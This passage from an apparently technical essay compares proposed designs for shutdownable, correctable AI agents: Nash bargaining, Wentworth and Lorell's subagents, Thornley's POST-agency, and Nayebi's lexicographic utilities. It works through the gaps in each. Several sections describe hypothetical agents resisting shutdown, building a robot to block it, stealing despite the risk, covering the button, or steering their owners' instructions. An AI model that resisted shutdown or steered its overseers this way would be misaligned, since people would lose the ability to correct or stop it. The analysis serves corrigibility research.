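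Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The choice of plan doesn't depend on the units or zeros of the goals. No other plan is better than the chosen one for one side without being worse for the other. Sides in symmetrical positions get equal gains. Removing a plan that the rule wouldn't choose doesn't change its choice. This last condition gives bargaining an advantage over the variance rule. In the timber example, the two sides would toss a fair coin between chair timber and table timber, whether or not another merchant offered the same chair timber.

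The disagreement point and the bargaining weights are new constants, though. A designer can favour one side by raising the two gains to the powers w_C and w_T, unequal weights that add up to 1. In the third row below, the workshop spends 25 hours on chairs and wastes the rest if there is no agreement.

| Ready if the sides fail to agree | Weights on chairs / tables | Hours on chairs / tables |
|---|---|---|
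| Nothing | 1/2 / 1/2 | 50 / 50 |
| Nothing | 2/3 / 1/3 | 67 / 33 |
| 5 chairs, no tables | 1/2 / 1/2 | 71 / 29 |

The number of representatives also affects how the hours are divided. If oak tables and pine tables each have a representative, and the same jigs serve both, giving all three representatives equal weight leaves only 33 hours for chairs.

The rule ignores scale even when the owner has an opinion about it. If a chair is worth two tables to the owner and the instructions are equally likely, the workshop should spend 80 hours on chairs, but the equal bargain still gives chairs only 50 hours. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would correct this, but the designer has to know the relative scale to choose them.

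The Nash product also leaves out how likely each instruction is. A designer could use the probabilities as weights, so that a 90% chance of chairs gives them 90 hours. This works while the agent can't reach the owner. Once it has a telephone, the probabilities p_i depend on what it does, and the logarithm of the weighted product is

Σ p_i·ln(a_i·m_i) = Σ p_i·ln m_i + Σ p_i·ln a_i.

The last sum has the same form as the offsets in U, so the scales matter again, and this time they affect steering. Suppose an agent could finish either 10 chairs or 6 tables. If it counts finished tables, it steers toward chairs, but counting table legs instead raises the table score from 6 to 24, and the agent then steers toward tables.

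Multiplying each goal's result by its probability also fails, because the agent would gain by making the owner less predictable. For example, moving the probability of chairs from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the product of the two probabilities from 0.09 to 0.25. The weights must therefore be numbers the agent can't change, like the reference weights described earlier.

### Subagents that take the button as fixed

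In *A shutdown problem proposal*, John Wentworth and David Lorell keep the two-action shutdown model of Soares and colleagues, but build the agent from two subagents that negotiate. One pursues the normal goal and evaluates every plan under do(unpressed), the causal calculation described earlier. The other pursues the shutdown goal and evaluates every plan under do(pressed). Both must approve each action, or the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

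The shutdown subagent plans as if the button will be pressed, and the other subagent plans as if it won't be. They can agree that whichever turns out to be right will control the second action, since neither expects to lose anything by this. For the first action, each can veto a plan that is worse for its goal than the default. For example, the shutdown subagent would veto building a machine that ignores the button. Neither will give anything up to influence the button, because nothing affects the button in the model it plans with. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident about this last claim.

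In the workshop, one subagent would plan as if the owner will certainly ask for chairs, and the other as if the owner will certainly ask for tables. Neither has a reason to call the owner to change the request, so they only have to agree on how to divide today's hours. If they have equal power and use Nash's rule, and nothing will be ready if they disagree, they split the hours 50/50.

The default action is the disagreement point, and it is hard to choose. If the default is to do nothing, which seems safe, a shutdown subagent may prefer it so strongly that it vetoes everything else. One commenter suggested adding a second way of doing nothing that also gives this subagent one unit of reward. The subagent would then have something to bargain for, but the designer would have to decide how much that unit counts against the subagent's other utilities.

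Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the normal goal. One commenter asked what this could mean when both sides have a veto, since the weaker side can still threaten to block everything unless it gets an equal share. According to a reply to a different comment, if the two subagents together act like a single maximiser of expected utility, the probability it assigns to a button press mostly reflects their bargaining power, not the evidence. Bargaining power then has the same effect as a reference weight, and the same weakness. A commenter pointed out that such an agent could lose money to anyone who bets that the button will depend on what people do. Someone proposed adding a third subagent with accurate beliefs to make money from these internal bets, but nobody could say whether it would bring back the incentive to influence the button.

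One objection in the comments concerned managing the news. Suppose there are three equally likely cases, and in the third the agent gains control of the button:

| Case | Normal goal | Shutdown goal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses the button | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody presses it | 0 | 0 |
| The agent controls it | 6 | −6 |

If the subagents used ordinary conditioning, both would want to leave the button unpressed in the third case. The normal goal's average given no press would be 3 instead of 0, and the shutdown goal's average given a press would be 0 instead of −3. The reply was that do() prevents this, because neither subagent's model contains a case where the agent controls the button. The commenter accepted that the example had assumed ordinary conditioning.

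Another worry is that neither subagent has a reason to protect or maintain the button. The shutdown subagent plans as if a press will happen even after someone has removed the button, so it has no reason to veto the removal. A reply in the thread confirmed this. The hope is only that the other subagent won't bother to remove a button it treats as harmless.

A shutdown subagent might also veto long-term investments, since it expects to be shut down before they return anything. One reply to this objection is that the two goals may value resources quite differently, so a purchase that greatly lowers the normal goal's utility may not lower the shutdown goal's utility at all. This reply works for shutdown but not for the workshop, where time spent making chairs can't be spent making tables.

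The last difficulty is the number of subagents. An assistant that might have to bake a cake, build a power station or start a pottery company would need a subagent for every possible request. With so many subagents able to veto, at least one would almost always object. A commenter replied that subagents for nearby shutdown times would have similar goals, so adding more of them needn't cause more vetoes. That reply doesn't apply to subagents for baking cakes and building power stations, because their goals aren't similar.

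### Preferences only within one length

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves two theorems besides the one discussed earlier about an agent that can prevent or cause a press. The first is that agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other. The second is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence a later press. One way to avoid these results is to drop the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes.

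An agent that can't rank two options has a preferential gap between them, which differs from indifference. If the workshop agent is indifferent between ten chairs and six tables, adding an eleventh chair makes it prefer the chairs. If it has a preferential gap, it may still have no preference after that addition.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have such gaps between any two trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are, and chooses between them at random. It still has ordinary preferences between many trajectories of the same length.

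This should not produce an agent that resists shutdown at random. A competent agent is never certain how long it will run, whatever it does, so its real choices are between gambles that give some probability to the same set of lengths. Thornley argues that it won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference among them, just as someone who likes all the flavours in an ice cream shop won't bribe the server to rig a draw between them. It follows that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

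In his example, an agent that makes paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Probability of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists. Thornley's agent compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, and allows the shutdown.

This comparison is easy because allowing shutdown is better at both lengths. To cover harder cases, Thornley adds further conditions and proves a result he calls Neutrality+. Let u_l(X) be the expected utility of option X if the agent's trajectory has length l. The agent then chooses X over Y whenever

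Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y),

where the sums run over all the lengths. Their probabilities don't appear, so the agent behaves like a maximiser of expected utility that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down.

Offsets have no effect in this formula, because adding a constant at one length adds the same amount to both sides. Relative scales still matter. Suppose the agent can take $1 now, or make an investment that pays $3 later if the agent is still running. With equal scales, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. If utility on the short trajectory is scaled by s, taking the dollar scores s + 1, and the agent takes it if s is greater than 2. The designer has to choose a relative scale between lengths before the agent can decide how much to prepare for running longer.

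Thornley sets these scales by training the agent to be indifferent between two gambles, each with a 50% chance of a short trajectory and a 50% chance of a long one. One gamble adds a dollar to the short trajectory, and the other adds it to the long one. The designer also has to check that slightly improving either gamble makes the agent choose it, since otherwise the agent might have a preferential gap between the gambles instead of being indifferent. Thornley points out that suitable scales can make the agent act as if the trajectory lengths had any given set of fixed probabilities. With n lengths, the designer still has to set n − 1 relative scales.

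The formula doesn't require l to be a length. If we replace lengths with instructions, the workshop agent maximises Σ a_i·m_i(x) and ignores the telephone as a way to change the request. With equal scales, it spends 50 hours preparing for each goal, as an agent with equal reference weights does.

Thornley's agent differs in that it evaluates each length by ordinary conditioning, so it can still manage the news. In one of his cases, the agent can build a robot that will block an early shutdown only after good news about a coin. Expected utility given a late shutdown is then 3.33 with the robot and 2.5 without, because the news is good in a larger share of the cases where the agent keeps running. An early shutdown is worth 2 either way, so the agent builds the robot. If building the robot lowers utility by one unit, it makes the agent worse off whether shutdown is early or late, so the agent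 doesn't build it. Thornley expects such losses to prevent most of these schemes. That is plausible when a commitment takes a lot of resources, but an agent that controls other software could make some commitments with very few.

The agent can also be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down early. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1% to 99%, which lowers expected earnings from $100 to about $3. The agent steals anyway, because stealing gets it a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is a good answer for small thefts, but retraining can't undo permanent damage. The agent might also build a factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. To guard against accidents like this,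 Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

The training evidence comes from experiments in small grid worlds. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in these worlds, where a button could delay shutdown. The reward encouraged agents to vary the length of the game. The trained agents chose each length almost equally often and collected nearly as many coins as possible at each. Cullen and colleagues judged the coins against the most an agent could collect at that length, so how much success at each length counted depended on a form of normalisation.

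### Putting one goal strictly first

Under strict priority, the agent compares two plans by the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. The goals need no exchange rate, because no gain in the second can make up for any loss in the first. Such preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that no outcome may outweigh all the others however small its probability. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe agents need utilities of this kind, along with preferential gaps.

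Ties are rare when the agent can always improve the first goal a little. If the workshop puts chairs first, every extra hour adds something to the chairs, so the agent spends all 100 hours on them. It does this even though the last hour adds only a twentieth of a chair, while the first hour on tables would have added a whole table. If the agent had a telephone, it would also give up any number of tables to make a request for chairs slightly more likely. If the first goal were a reliable shutdown button, the result would be the endless checking that Soares and colleagues warned about.

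Setting a minimum avoids this. If the designer requires at least three tables and then gives chairs priority, the agent spends 9 hours on tables and 91 on chairs, and makes 9.5 chairs. But the designer has to choose the number of tables to require, and this minimum has the same limit as Holtman's.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses this idea for an agent that people can correct and shut down. The agent can act at once and disable the off switch, wait for a human to approve its action, or turn itself off. It has five utility functions, in order of priority:

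| Function | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| U₁ | Waiting for approval | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching off |
| U₂ | Keeping the off switch working | 0 for no change, down to −1 |
| U₃ | Telling the truth | 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 |
| U₄ | Avoiding side effects | 0 for none, down to −1 |
| U₅ | Doing the task | Between −B and B |

The first four functions have a maximum the agent can reach, which is their most useful feature here. Once the agent has waited, told the truth and left the switch alone, it can't score higher on them, so it goes on to its task instead of trying forever to make itself safer.

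Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic, which is the technical term for strict priority. The agent actually maximises an ordinary weighted sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, with weights that satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)·α₅.

The number c_min is a negative value of U₄. A side effect with penalty c lowers the agent's utility by |c|·α₄, and the task can raise it by at most 2B·α₅. The third condition therefore rules out any side effect with a penalty of at least |c_min|, but a milder one may still be worthwhile. Suppose B is 10, the smallest penalty that matters, |c_min|, is 0.1, and α₅ is 1. Then α₄ must be above 200. If the designer counts table legs instead of tables, B rises to 40 and α₄ must be above 800.

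The design still needs scales, but they only have to be large enough. This is easier than finding an exact exchange rate, provided the designer knows how much the task could be worth and how small a harm matters. None of the conditions sets a minimum for α₂ beyond its place in the order. In the one-round game this is harmless, because an agent that waits leaves the switch working. Over many rounds, an agent could accept slight damage to the switch unless U₄ also penalises that damage enough.

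Steering also depends on U₄. In the 2026 version of the design, U₄ penalizes changes in the chance that the agent is soon switched off, even when a truthful message causes them. But U₄ is an average over all the quantities on the designer's list. If there are 20 and a message changes only this one, by 0.1, the penalty is 0.005. At a weight of 201, that lowers the agent's utility by about one unit, so the agent sends the message if it expects to gain more than that on its task. To prevent this, the designer has to set |c_min| to 0.005 or less, which raises the minimum for α₄ to 4,000.

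If every useful plan has side effects, a large weight on the penalty can stop the agent from acting. At a weight of 201, a plan with a task utility of 10 and a penalty of 0.2 scores 10 − (201 × 0.2) = −30.2. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent stays idle.

Nayebi also has a theorem for many rounds, but it is much weaker evidence for the design than the one-round result because its assumptions are very restrictive. It discounts utility by a factor γ for each round of delay, and requires each of three safety margins to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One of the margins is always smaller than α₄, while the conditions above make the sum larger than 4.5·α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, so the agent must give the next round less than a tenth of the weight of this one. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights when γ is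 close to 1, but this can't meet the requirement because larger weights also raise the sum. Even when γ is small enough, the theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure grows more than tenfold with each extra round.

### How the designs compare

The agents in the first three rows below prepare as if they can't change the instruction. The designs in the last two rows depend on which goals the designer puts first.

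| Design | Does the agent steer the instruction? | Does it prepare for several instructions? | Which constants remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining with fixed weights | Not just to make an instruction more likely | Yes | Disagreement point, bargaining weights, number of representatives |
| Wentworth and Lorell's subagents | No, if do() works as intended, but they don't protect the button | Yes, as far as each subagent can bargain for it | Default action, bargaining power |
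| Thornley's agent | It won't pay to change the probabilities, but may manage the news | Yes | Relative scales between lengths |
| Strict priority between chairs and tables | Yes, toward the first goal | Only when this costs the first goal nothing | Order of the goals, any minimum |
| Nayebi's agent | Only if the penalty is too small | It keeps shutdown possible, with no separate rule for other instructions | Sizes of the weights, bound on the task, smallest penalty, list of protected quantities |
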